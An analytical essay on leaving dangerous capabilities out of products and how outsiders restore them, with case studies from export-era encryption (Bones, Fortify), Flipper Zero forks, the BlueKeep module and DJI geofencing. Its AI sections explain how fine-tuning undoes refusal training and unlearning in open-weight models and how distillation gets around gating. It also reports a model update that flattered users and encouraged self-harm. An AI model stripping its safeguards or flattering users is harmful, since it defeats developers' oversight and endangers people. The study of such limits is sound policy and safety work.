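# Leaving dangerous capabilities out of software and AI models, and how often they are put back

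## What it means to leave a capability out, and to put it back

Capability omission is the practice of shipping a software tool or an AI model without a dangerous ability it could have had. The products are usually dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve both harmless and harmful people. For example, encryption protects smugglers as well as banks, and a model that can explain how viruses spread may help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to cause harm. Restoration is any later step by which someone other than the maker adds the omitted ability. How much an omission achieves depends a good deal on how hard restoration is.

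Putting a capability back can be hard in different ways. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote Kerberos, a system that lets users of a computer network prove who they are, but US export controls kept MIT from sending the encryption code abroad (*Kerberos 4*). MIT therefore made an export edition, Bones, by deleting the encryption routines. It also deleted the calls to them, which are the lines elsewhere in the program that run those routines, as Gilmore (1994) told the US State Department in *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones*. By September 1990 Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, had put both back, according to news that Oxbrow (1990) passed on to the Kerberos mailing list in *export Bones.tar.Z*. Young named the result eBones.

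When a developer trains a language model to decline questions about weapons, the training does not delete the capability. If the developer then publishes the model for download, anyone with a copy can undo the refusals with a little more training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among leading AI developers, reports that dozens of examples are sometimes enough.

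Young had to write the part that the package lacked, while the person retraining the model to stop refusing supplies almost nothing, because the knowledge is already inside. A missing ability is often harder to restore than a hidden one, but the difficulty also depends on whether a copy of the missing part is available elsewhere. Young's job was manageable partly because the missing part was the Data Encryption Standard, an algorithm that the US government had itself published.

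### Source code and trained weights

Programmers write a program as source code, text that tells the computer what to do. Someone who has the source code can find the part that does a dangerous thing, remove it, and read the rest to check that it is gone. Someone else with the code can write that part back in. A modified copy of the code that people other than the makers maintain is called a fork. It behaves like the original at first, then differs more as they make more changes.

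AI models, by contrast, learn to do tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how strongly the model's internal units act on one another. No line of these numbers contains the facts about viruses, so a developer who wants to remove those facts cannot delete them as MIT deleted its encryption routines, or confirm by reading the weights that they are gone.

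Training happens in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Refusal training is usually a kind of fine-tuning. The developer shows the model dangerous requests together with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it declines such requests by itself.

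*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining, which is far more expensive than fine-tuning a finished model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 rates, and the resources for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning past a safeguard may take only minutes and tens of dollars, even if the safeguard holds out for thousands of training steps (a step is one small update of the weights). Someone who restores an ability this way starts from the downloaded model and does not have to repeat the maker's investment.

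That assumes people can download the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer of a closed-weight model can therefore withdraw an update after releasing it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. An open-weight model that someone has fine-tuned and republished is roughly like a software fork, except that nobody can read the changes to see what they do.

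### Five states of a dangerous ability

A capability that a product does not offer its users can be in any of five states, and each state requires different work to restore it.

The maker may *never have built it*, or the model may never have learned it. In software this just means that nobody wrote the feature. In AI the usual method is data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data before the model sees it. Anyone who wants to restore the ability then has to bring it in from outside. The absence can be less complete than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from material that is harmless item by item. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that their filtered models could still use the filtered biology when someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool,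 so a system built around a filtered model may still have the ability.

The maker may also have built the ability and *removed it afterwards*, as MIT did with Bones. Attempting this with a trained model is called unlearning. The developer alters the weights so that the model loses, or appears to lose, the knowledge the developer wants gone (the forget domain) while keeping the rest (the retain domain). The forget domain might be virology with weapons uses, and the retain domain the rest of biology. The Frontier Model Forum classes both unlearning and data filtering as "capability limitation", which is reasonable in that both aim to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. But the knowledge may be recoverable from an unlearned model, whereas a model that never learned the subject has nothing to recover. According to the same survey, modest fine-tuning with small datasets may reverse unlearning.

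*Suppression* leaves the ability inside the product but switches it off, or trains the model not to show it. A feature behind a disabled setting is suppressed, and so is knowledge that a model has been trained to refuse to discuss. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities as they were. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, similarly wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning in general typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them.

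Removal is easy to distinguish from suppression in source code, but not in a model's weights. Since nobody can read the weights, the practical test is to try to restore the ability and see how long it takes. If it returns much sooner than a model without the knowledge could learn it, some of it was probably still there. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards, added to models after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on text about the missing subject.

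*Gating* keeps the ability intact but controls who may use it, through filters, accounts or vetting. A developer might block questions about pathogens for the general public and let verified medical researchers ask them. Someone trying to restore the ability can get past the gate or train another model on the gated model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this second technique, called distillation, can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even from closed models. Gating depends on the developer running the product, because users who download a model's weights can run it without any filter shipped alongside them.

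Finally, the maker may *withhold the whole product*. Outsiders then have no public version to restore the capability to, so they must steal the product, build an equivalent or find a substitute. AI developers worry about theft, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed and publicly documented case of stolen model weights was known as of December 2025.

Makers often combine these measures. A company can filter some of the training data, train the model to refuse requests for what it learned anyway, and put a gate in front of the model. If the company later publishes the weights, copies of the model keep only the first two measures.

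### The barrier to a misuser

Suppose someone wants to misuse an ability that a maker has left out. They can restore it, at a cost *R*, or they can get the same thing from a substitute (another product, a textbook, a hired expert) at a cost *S*. A misuser who watches the budget takes the cheaper route, so the barrier is the smaller of the two costs:

barrier = min(*R*, *S*)

The rule is old in computer security. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) draws the possible attacks on a system as a branching diagram. If the branches are alternatives, the cost to the attacker is that of the cheapest branch. If an attack needs several steps, their costs add up. (*R* is a sum of this kind, made up of expertise, data, computing and testing.) In one example, with made-up prices, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the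 owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker hires thugs instead.

Omissions work the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that restoring a capability costs $10,000 and a substitute costs $2,000. The barrier is $2,000, and it stays there even if the maker raises the cost of restoration, *R*, to $100,000. If there is no substitute, the barrier is the full $10,000, and every dollar added to *R* raises it. Tamper resistance, which is how much further training or alteration a safeguard withstands before the ability returns, matters in this second case. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can hope to make *R* large but not infinite.

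Now suppose there is no substitute, and one misuser spends the $10,000 to restore the capability and puts the restored version online. The next user only has to find a copy and run it, which might cost $20. If a thousand people do this, the whole group spends $30,000, or about $30 each, but everyone except the first person spends only about $20. Once a copy is public, the barrier for everyone else is the smallest of three costs: restoring the capability, using a substitute, or finding and running a copy, which is usually very cheap.

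In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues worked out this second half of the model for music and films. They assumed that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will get past any copy protection on a widely distributed product, that people copy what is possible and interesting to copy, and that fast networks connect them. Protected material therefore leaks and spreads to people who could never have broken the protection. They used the term "break-once, break everywhere" for the property that protection systems try to avoid. An open-weight model has this property to a high degree, since everyone downloads the same file. But popular songs interest millions of people, and a restored ability that interests a few dozen may not spread nearly as well.

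The first person to restore a capability may not intend to misuse it. With a substitute on sale for $2,000, nobody who only wanted to do harm would pay $10,000 for restoration. But a hobbyist, a researcher or a firm with a lawful use for the product might, and might publish the result for good reasons. Young, for example, was restoring a security feature. A maker who estimates *R* by imagining a lone criminal on a budget will therefore tend to overestimate how long the omission will last.

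Kapoor and colleagues are the main source for the substitute half of the model. They argue for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technologies such as web search already pose. A model that provides facts about pathogens adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this standard and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They said this made the studies insufficient to show an added risk, but not wrong.

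The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a serious difficulty with judging releases one at a time: small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. The cost model shows why, because each release becomes one of the substitutes against which people judge the next. If ten releases in a row each cut the lowest price of an ability by a tenth (invented figures again), a $10,000 barrier falls to about $3,500, and each maker could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. This does not refute the idea of marginal risk, but it means that the answer depends on the baseline, and a baseline that moves with every release will hide the total increase.

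The model is crude in other respects. It uses money to represent skill, time and willingness to risk prison, which Schneier stresses differ between attackers and change over the years. A substitute may also be a poor one. Photo-editing software could produce faked sexual images of real people long before AI, but Kapoor and colleagues note that a published model fine-tuned for the purpose is much easier for non-experts to use. For them, *S* had been high whatever the price of the software. Misusers may also be held back by something other than lacking the capability. For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier, in which case *R* and *S* would be poor measures of the danger.

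### Three questions for every case

Comparing omissions as different as those in a 1990 network program and a 2026 language model requires asking the same questions about each.

The work needed to restore a capability can be measured in weeks of programming, training steps, dollars or examples, which are hard to convert into one another. The result can also depend on who measures it. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, while the best result they know of from testers other than the inventors is around several hundred steps.

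A restored version can be partial, unreliable or worse than the original at everything else. Young's first release, for example, was not yet compatible with MIT's own encryption routines. Restored abilities are harder to judge in AI models, because researchers cannot responsibly test for the real dangerous skill and so test for something close to it. They usually use WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing it. If a model recovers its WMDP score, it can answer those questions again, but that is weak evidence about whether it could help anyone do harm.

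The cost model leaves out legitimate users, though they are nearly always the larger group. In a 1995 exchange on the Kerberos mailing list, one participant warned a would-be user in Mexico that Bones let programs run but provided no security, which was the whole reason for wanting Kerberos; Smxrgrav recommended eBones instead. Legitimate users of AI models face the same kind of loss in less obvious forms. The Frontier Model Forum mentions models that become too cautious and decline ordinary medical questions, and it warns that filtering out all dual-use science would badly damage a model's usefulness in research, medicine and computer security. These users are affected from the day of release, whether or not anyone ever restores the capability. If a restored copy does appear, those who keep to the official version are the most likely to remain affected.

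## Encryption removed from exported software

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armies, so the United States classed all of it as munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how it stayed in that class long after banks and computer companies began to need it. An exporter of munitions needed a separate licence that named the customer, and the State Department could refuse one on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Officials could not easily allow sales to banks while blocking sales to armies, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message.

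In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export clearance for approved ciphers with keys no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Forty bits allow about a trillion keys, which a personal computer of 1992 could search in a month or so. Customers inside the United States could have 128-bit keys, which allow 2⁸⁸ times as many values.

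### Bones and eBones

Bones began as a way of getting Kerberos to Bond University in Australia. In January 1989 Jerome Saltzer of MIT reported that lawyers at IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation had agreed that an edition with no calls to encryption could be exported as ordinary software. Saltzer (1989) explained in *Kerberos export plan, issues, and action items* that the calls themselves had to be removed. If the encryption routines were only replaced with dummies, the program would still have places ready for encryption, and the NSA would regard it as "ancillary encryption equipment" and require a licence for every case.

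Saltzer knew that anyone with some skill could forge a user's credentials in the edition without encryption. It was useful to Bond mainly because MIT's other network programs were written to use Kerberos, and could now run without being rewritten. When a colleague asked whether the edition needed a different name, so that nobody would mistake it for a security system, Saltzer asked if anyone knew the name of a toothless Greek dog.

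MIT had also considered leaving the encryption in and hiding it. The routines that check a user's identity can also encrypt private messages, and the government wanted to control that use. In *Change in Export Rules*, a message of June 1989, Saltzer thought that MIT could hide these routines in a binary, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. A determined hacker could still get at them, but Saltzer understood that the authorities did not see this as the main threat. Saltzer could think of no way to hide the routines in source code, which foreign universities wanted for research.

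The release date of Bones has to be pieced together. MIT released Kerberos 4 itself on 24 January 1989, according to *Kerberos 4*. The copy of Bones that Gilmore later submitted to the State Department carries the label 900104, apparently 4 January 1990, and includes a sixth set of corrections that Kohl (1989), in *Kerberos PATCH 6 now available*, had announced on 2 October 1989. By 29 May 1990 MIT was selling Bones to foreign buyers on tape for $400, as Mensch (1990) advertised in *Project Athena software now available on tape!*

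Young had encryption working in Bones at Bond University by 29 August, according to a message that Kohl forwarded to the Kerberos developers (*Eric the Young*, 1990). The announcement of eBones followed on 12 September, a little over eight months after the date on the label. Bond may have had a stripped copy before that date, since MIT was already preparing one in January 1989. Young may also have spent only part of the eight months on the work.

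The file sizes in the announcement that Oxbrow passed on give a rough idea of how much work it took to restore the encryption. In compressed form, the new encryption routines took up 33 kilobytes and the patch that restored the calls took up 16, out of 666 for the whole of eBones. Young therefore supplied roughly 7% of the package, and about a third of his contribution replaced the calls that the lawyers had insisted on removing.

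The harder part was making the new code work with the old. Young had tried it on only one type of computer and needed a working American copy to test it against. An export edition of Digital's operating system seemed likely to contain one, but it left out the encryption programmers needed. In October, in *Re: So much for kerberos in Ultrix 4.0*, Young (1990) complained of being unable to call the routines a replacement for MIT's without such a test. Five years later, in a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Young (1995) believed that others had since fixed the problem and that eBones worked fully with MIT's version.

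By 1995 the free operating system FreeBSD included eBones (Håvard, 1995, *KerberosIV for non-US citizens*). eBones could check identities and, according to Young's release notes, *eBones p9.README*, could also encrypt everything sent during a remote login, which was what the export rules were meant to prevent. Gilmore reported in May 1994 that Bones itself had received formal export permission only that year, when eBones was more than three years old.

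### Fortify for Netscape

Netscape, which made one of the most popular browsers of the 1990s, did what Saltzer had thought possible for binaries. Its export edition kept the strong ciphers but limited the keys. When a cipher needed a 128-bit key, the browser generated 40 secret bits and sent the other 88 unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only 40. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, as McKay (1997) recounts in *Fortify for Netscape*.

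Farrell McKay, a programmer in Sydney, wrote Fortify to remove the limit. The free program altered the user's copy of the browser in what McKay called a small number of specific places, so that it used 128-bit keys whenever the other side supported them. McKay stated that Fortify added no new functionality, left the ciphers unchanged, and made the browser's encryption as strong as the American edition's. Users could reverse the change. Later versions also added longer keys for identifying the user and strong encryption for e-mail, according to the software archive Packet Storm.

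By October 1997 Netscape had an official way to unlock the stronger ciphers. Its newer browser, Communicator 4, switched them on for particular servers approved for export, according to a company notice to foreign customers quoted in *Re: Fortify* (1998). This was gating, but the browser enforced the restriction on the user's own computer, where Fortify could remove it. Outside the United States only certified banks could apply for approval, and McKay knew of none that had received it.

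Installing Fortify took little skill. A user who needed 128-bit encryption for a financial site called the process "simplicity itself" in *Netscape & Strong Encryption*, a message to a Linux mailing list. Fortify altered only browser versions that it recognised, so McKay had to extend it as Netscape released new ones. By May 1998, Fortify covered eight groups of operating systems, up from six the previous October (McKay, 1998, *Fortify now on Linux_glibc2*).

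### Absent code and suppressed code

Young had to write a cipher and fit it into a program that no longer had a place for it. McKay didn't have to write a cipher, but had to find the right places to change in a finished program, and then find them again in other versions. Neither announcement gives the hours worked, so we can't compare the effort precisely, but the difference in results is clearer. Fortify gave users Netscape's own encryption, which already worked with every full-strength server. Young's cipher was a reconstruction, and for some time after its release it was uncertain whether it matched the original.

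Code written to replace something missing can be useful elsewhere. Young wrote a general encryption library for eBones, and *KERBEROS* (eay, 1995), a note on how to use it with Bones, is still in the source code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. McKay's changes, however, were useful only for particular copies of Netscape.

Substitutes were also easy to get in both cases. According to Young, several versions of the missing encryption library were already available outside the United States, and Scanlon's *Re: Kerberos availability* (1995) quotes a user who had seen the full American Kerberos running in Australia. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015) that foreigners could download the strong version of Netscape by getting past a weak check on their internet address. Stronger safeguards in either exported product would therefore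 have done little to stop a determined person from getting the encryption.

Young and McKay were improving their users' security, so the two cases are limited evidence about misuse. MIT wanted Bones restored. It told foreign buyers in its advertisement that they would have to add the encryption calls themselves, and Kohl forwarded Young's message as news on the "rest" of converting Bones to Kerberos. Young could publish the work under a real name and ask strangers to report faults, and McKay could ask for access to computers on which to extend Fortify. Someone restoring an ability in order to hurt people would have fewer potential helpers and would have to be careful about asking them. Writing a missing part is technically different from switching on a hidden one whatever the motive, but motive probably affects how quickly help arrives.

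### How many people stayed with weak encryption

Two free restorations of the encryption were effective, but Diffie and Landau, who argued for loosening the export rules, still judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. This is because intelligence agencies' equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting, but if many do, even weakly, the agency has to store far more than it can use.

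The cost model for a single misuser fits this aim badly, because an agency that intercepts in bulk cares about what most people use. Young and McKay could help everyone who looked for strong encryption and still have little effect on the people who never thought about it. The rules also weakened products inside the United States, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger edition for the home market cost the company extra and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was worse.

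Published counts of browsers left at 40-bit encryption are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from web servers. Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*, which draws on the company's regular server surveys, reports that in January 2000 more than 40% of secure sites outside the United States offered only weak ciphers. Visitors to those sites got weak encryption even if they had installed Fortify.

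An earlier Netcraft survey had found that about one in three non-American sites were capable of 128-bit encryption. InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions* presented this as a sign that the rules had done little to inconvenience foreign businesses. That reading is odd, because about two in three sites were not capable of it, though some may not have wanted it and some countries had their own restrictions.

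The government relaxed the rules in stages. On 30 December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. In September 1998 officials eased exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits. The decisive change, the Bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* of 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government customers. Netscape then offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, as InternetNews reported in *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. Fortify had come out a little over two years before that browser was offered worldwide, and eBones more than nine years before the 2000 rule.

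Servers were slow to change after the law was relaxed. Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* reported that about 18% of secure servers in a later survey had public keys short enough to be at risk. The share was 15% in the United States, 26.5% in Britain and 41% in France, which had also had strict laws of its own. Netcraft suggested that few owners felt pressure to change because browsers showed the same lock symbol whatever the strength of the key.

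### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

The weak ciphers outlasted the rules because Netscape had built them into SSL, its protocol for encrypting web traffic (since succeeded by TLS). SSL had to connect American servers with weak foreign browsers as well as strong domestic ones. Each connection therefore began with a step that selected the best cipher both computers supported, and the options included "export-grade" ciphers. For RSA, a method for exchanging a secret key, export-grade meant a public key of at most 512 bits. After 2000, modern browsers stopped offering these ciphers, but many servers still accepted them.

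On 3 March 2015 researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA announced a flaw called FREAK. Someone able to intercept a connection could replace the browser's request with one for export-grade encryption, and a bug in many browsers made them accept the weak key that the server sent back. The attacker then had to break the key, which Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania did in about seven and a half hours for $104 of rented computing, according to Green. Many servers reused the same weak key until they restarted, so breaking one key could expose many visitors.

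Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA on the day FREAK was announced. They included the websites of the White House and the NSA. The share soon fell to 6.5%, but among the million most popular sites it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Most of the affected servers seem to have belonged to a few large content delivery networks, which could fix thousands of sites at once. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) documents that a server used by the state's online voting system was still vulnerable when FREAK became public, less than two weeks before an election.

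Later that year a second flaw, Logjam, was found to let an attacker force a connection to use export-grade Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a key. This flaw was in the protocol rather than in browsers. For *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week on preparatory computation for one 512-bit group, the set of numbers on which the method works. Many servers used the same group, so an attacker could do that computation once and use it against all of them. When Logjam was published, 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable, according to *The problem of popular primes* (2016).

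Both flaws endangered people, including Americans, whose browsers requested only strong encryption. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) blamed the export rules for weakening the design of the protocol itself. Old options are slow to disappear. TLS 1.0, standardised in 1999, still included export ciphers, and in *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) found that between 10% and 18% of domains, depending on the sample, still accepted TLS 1.0 or its successor, 1.1. Far fewer may remain vulnerable to FREAK, because a server can accept the old protocol but refuse its export ciphers.

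Bones left no comparable weakness in MIT's own Kerberos, because MIT had removed the encryption from a separate copy instead of adding a weak option to the original. The outcome might have been different, because Saltzer recommended in a January 1989 memo that the next version of Kerberos indicate which encryption it was using, if any, so that the strong, weak and unencrypted editions could coexist and perhaps communicate.

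## Features left out of security tools, radios and drones

US export law largely determined what MIT and Netscape left out, but the makers of three more recent products had more choice. Flipper Devices limits what its pocket radio can transmit, partly to satisfy regulators and partly for security. In 2019 Rapid7, a computer security company, published code for breaking into Windows machines, with one convenient part still missing. DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, kept its aircraft out of restricted airspace for more than a decade, although no US rule required it. Outsiders removed the limits on the radio and the drones, and attackers used the Windows code without waiting for the missing part.

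### Flipper Zero and its forks

Flipper Zero is a palm-sized device for testing the radio and contactless systems that open doors, gates and cars. It cost $169 in 2024, according to PCMag. Security researchers use it to look for weaknesses, and some owners just want a spare remote control. Its radio chip is a common part that came out in 2007.

Flipper Devices publishes the source code of its firmware, the software that runs the device. According to Flipper Devices' *Frequencies*, the device's radio can receive signals across three wide bands but transmits only on frequencies open to civilian use in the owner's region. A new device cannot transmit until the owner installs an update, which determines the region and unlocks the permitted frequencies.

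This limit exists mainly for legal reasons. In *What does "RX only in your area" for sub-GHz garage door mean?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user named Bob wanted to replace the remote for a 25-year-old garage door in California. The device could record the signal but not send it. A company representative replied that Flipper Devices could not import the product without getting it certified for the whole United States. Bob gave up after the representative refused to help remove the limit and said that nobody could change the region stored in the device.

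The official firmware also restricts what owners can do with rolling codes. An old-fashioned remote sends the same static code every time, so anyone who records it can open the door later by playing it back. A rolling-code remote sends a different encrypted code at each press, and the receiver rejects codes it has already accepted. The official firmware can recognise some rolling codes, but according to Flipper Devices it saves a decoded signal only if the code is static. A user in the forum thread *Question about restrictions* wrote that the company's documentation gave "security reasons" for this, and also found that the firmware made an exception for one brand.

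Unleashed, a firmware fork by a small group called DarkFlippers, lifts both restrictions. The group's *Flipper Zero Unleashed Firmware* advertises transmission without regional limits, extra frequencies, and the ability to save and send many rolling codes. It also warns that extending the frequency range can damage the device, and says the group does not condone illegal use. The region stored permanently on the device has no effect under Unleashed, which does not enforce it.

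DarkFlippers does not date these changes, so it is unclear how long they took. Flipper Devices had already done part of the work. DarkFlippers credits one of the company's developers with the original code for several rolling-code systems, and its own lead developer, xMasterX, with the current versions. Unlike Young, who had to write a cipher for Bones, xMasterX could often start from code that could already decode the signals.

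Later forks were even easier to make. RogueMaster, for example, took its radio changes from Unleashed and added games and plugins. Maintaining a fork is harder. The first popular fork, MuddledBox, also removed the regional limits, but its developers abandoned it.

### Canada's proposed ban

On 8 February 2024, at a national summit on car theft, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced plans to ban the Flipper Zero. According to the press release quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Canadian government wants to ban Flipper Zero-type hacker tools*, the government would pursue "all avenues" to ban devices that copy the signals of remote car keys.

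Flipper Devices replied in *Our Response to the Canadian Government* that it knew of no officially confirmed theft using the Flipper Zero. Thieves who target keyless cars use equipment that relays signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house, so the car responds as if the key were beside it. These kits cost €5,000 to €14,000 and contain four radios, while the Flipper Zero has only one that could be used this way. Alex Kulagin, the company's chief operating officer, told Gizmodo that the device also lacks the hardware to block the owner's signal, which a thief would have to do to get past a rolling code.

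The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital rights group, agreed that the Flipper Zero was impractical for stealing cars. The Canadian government then retreated from a full ban to measures against illegitimate use, and PCMag reported that the government was considering licences. A later notice from the ministry, quoted on a University of Calgary blog, concerns "code grabbers", defined there as devices designed to copy the code from a car key and use it to get into the car. This definition is hard to apply to a Flipper Zero, because what the device can do depends on which firmware the owner has installed.

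Kulagin's defence assumed that the rolling codes themselves were sound. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Trade of ‘Flipper Zero’ Tech to Break into Cars* described hackers who sold extra software for unlocking cars made by Ford, Volkswagen, Kia and several other companies. Another news outlet, Straight Arrow News, had tested it successfully on a car. The price kept the number of users down, but other people were already cracking the software so that they could use it without paying. (DarkFlippers sell nothing, and warn that anyone who offers a paid version of Unleashed is a scammer.)

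Flipper Devices answered in *Can Flipper Zero really steal your car?* that the sellers were recycling old leaks. Carmakers had often used one secret key for a whole model line, so a single leak exposed every remote for that line, and researchers had documented the weakness by 2006. The company also pointed out that unlocking a car does not start its engine. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about car theft, but it does not address the theft of belongings from inside the car.

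In a statement added on 28 August to TechRadar's *Your car could be at risk* (2025), Flipper Devices said it still knew of no officially confirmed theft. The company has an interest in saying so, and a thief who opens a door by radio leaves no broken glass for the police to find. Still, the public evidence shows only that the software can open some cars, not how often anyone has used it to steal.

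### The BlueKeep module

BlueKeep is a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from another device. The flaw could let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable machine without a password. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019 and warned that a worm, a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, could exploit the flaw. WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, had exploited a similar one.

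By early June a researcher known as zerosum0x0 had written a working attack for Metasploit, a free set of tools that security testers use to break into networks with permission (Paganini, 2019, *Expert developed a MetaSploit module for the BlueKeep flaw*). Over the summer, researchers usually kept the attacks they developed private or made them harmless, according to Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit*.

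Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, released a public version on 6 September. By default it only identified the version of Windows and checked whether the machine was likely to be vulnerable. To exploit the machine, the user had to enter details of the target by hand, and the wrong details would crash the machine.

Rapid7 wrote in *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that the module did not "currently" support automatic targeting, and that it looked forward to adding this with the community's help. It did not present the omission as a safety measure, although it looks like one. It also wanted help making the attack more reliable and extending it to more targets. Rapid7 said it published the module because defenders, especially those who depend on free tools, need access to the same attacks as their opponents. People in computer security have long disputed this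 position. Three weeks after publishing the module, Rapid7 made it an official part of Metasploit, and users still had to configure it for each target, according to the company's *BlueKeep is Here* (2019).

Microsoft (2019) saw Remote Desktop crashes rise from 10 to 100 a day, starting on the day Rapid7 released its module. Some of these may have come from people testing their own machines. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, had better evidence of attacks. His honeypots, which are computers left exposed as bait, began to crash on 23 October, less than seven weeks after the release. Sophos reports that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, analysed the attack and found that it used Rapid7's module.

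When the attack did not crash the computer, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft concluded that the same people had probably run a mining campaign in September and had since added BlueKeep to their methods.

The attackers did not need anyone to restore automatic targeting. Microsoft found that human operators were behind the attacks and had probably begun by scanning the internet for exposed machines. The operators presumably chose or guessed the settings themselves.

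Leaving out automatic targeting may still have limited the damage. In September, Rapid7 cited a count of just over a million vulnerable machines. If an attacker had to spend ten minutes on each (an invented figure), a thousand machines would take about a week of non-stop work, but a million would take 19 years. Young restored encryption to Bones once for everyone, whereas here every attacker has to repeat the work for every machine until somebody automates the targeting.

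No BlueKeep worm had appeared by early November, but it is hard to attribute much of this to the missing feature, because the module was also unreliable, and a worm that crashes the machines it reaches will not spread far. Trend Micro's *BlueKeep Exploit Will Get an Update Following Recent Attacks* reports that the researcher Sean Dillon traced the crashes to a conflict with Microsoft's fix for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors. The crashes had also revealed the attackers' activity, and Trend Micro warned that a planned update to the module would make attacks more reliable and harder to notice.

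Rapid7 argued that publishing the module would help defenders. Some did benefit, because Microsoft had built a way to detect the module by early September and could protect customers who used its security service. But the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found that the rate at which owners fixed their machines had been falling since May, and that news of real attacks did not change this.

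### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. Fortune (2015) reported that the drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas and would not enter them. These areas typically included airports, prisons and military bases. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone, stopped and hovered if it reached the border, and landed by itself if it got in. The system also involved gating, since owners could ask DJI to unlock some zones.

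DJI (2025) describes the aim as preventing people from flying into restricted airspace by accident. But in 2017 the company also reportedly created no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria to stop Islamic State fighters, who were attaching bombs to commercial drones (Engadget, *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists*, 2017).

DJI programmed a no-fly zone around Washington into its drones after one crashed on the White House grounds. Schneier (2015), in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, compared the restriction to the digital locks on music and films and expected it to fail in all the same ways. The first reader to comment thought the restriction made sense because its purpose was not to stop malicious pilots.

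By June 2017, Coptersafe was offering modifications that removed the limits, according to DroneLife (2017). They worked even where DJI's own unlocking system did not allow flights, such as directly above a runway. Coptersafe's spokesperson said that many requests came from firefighters, emergency services and police. The company had an interest in saying this, but the demand is believable because official permission involved paperwork. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide for emergency services, includes a model letter for agencies to send to DJI on headed paper.

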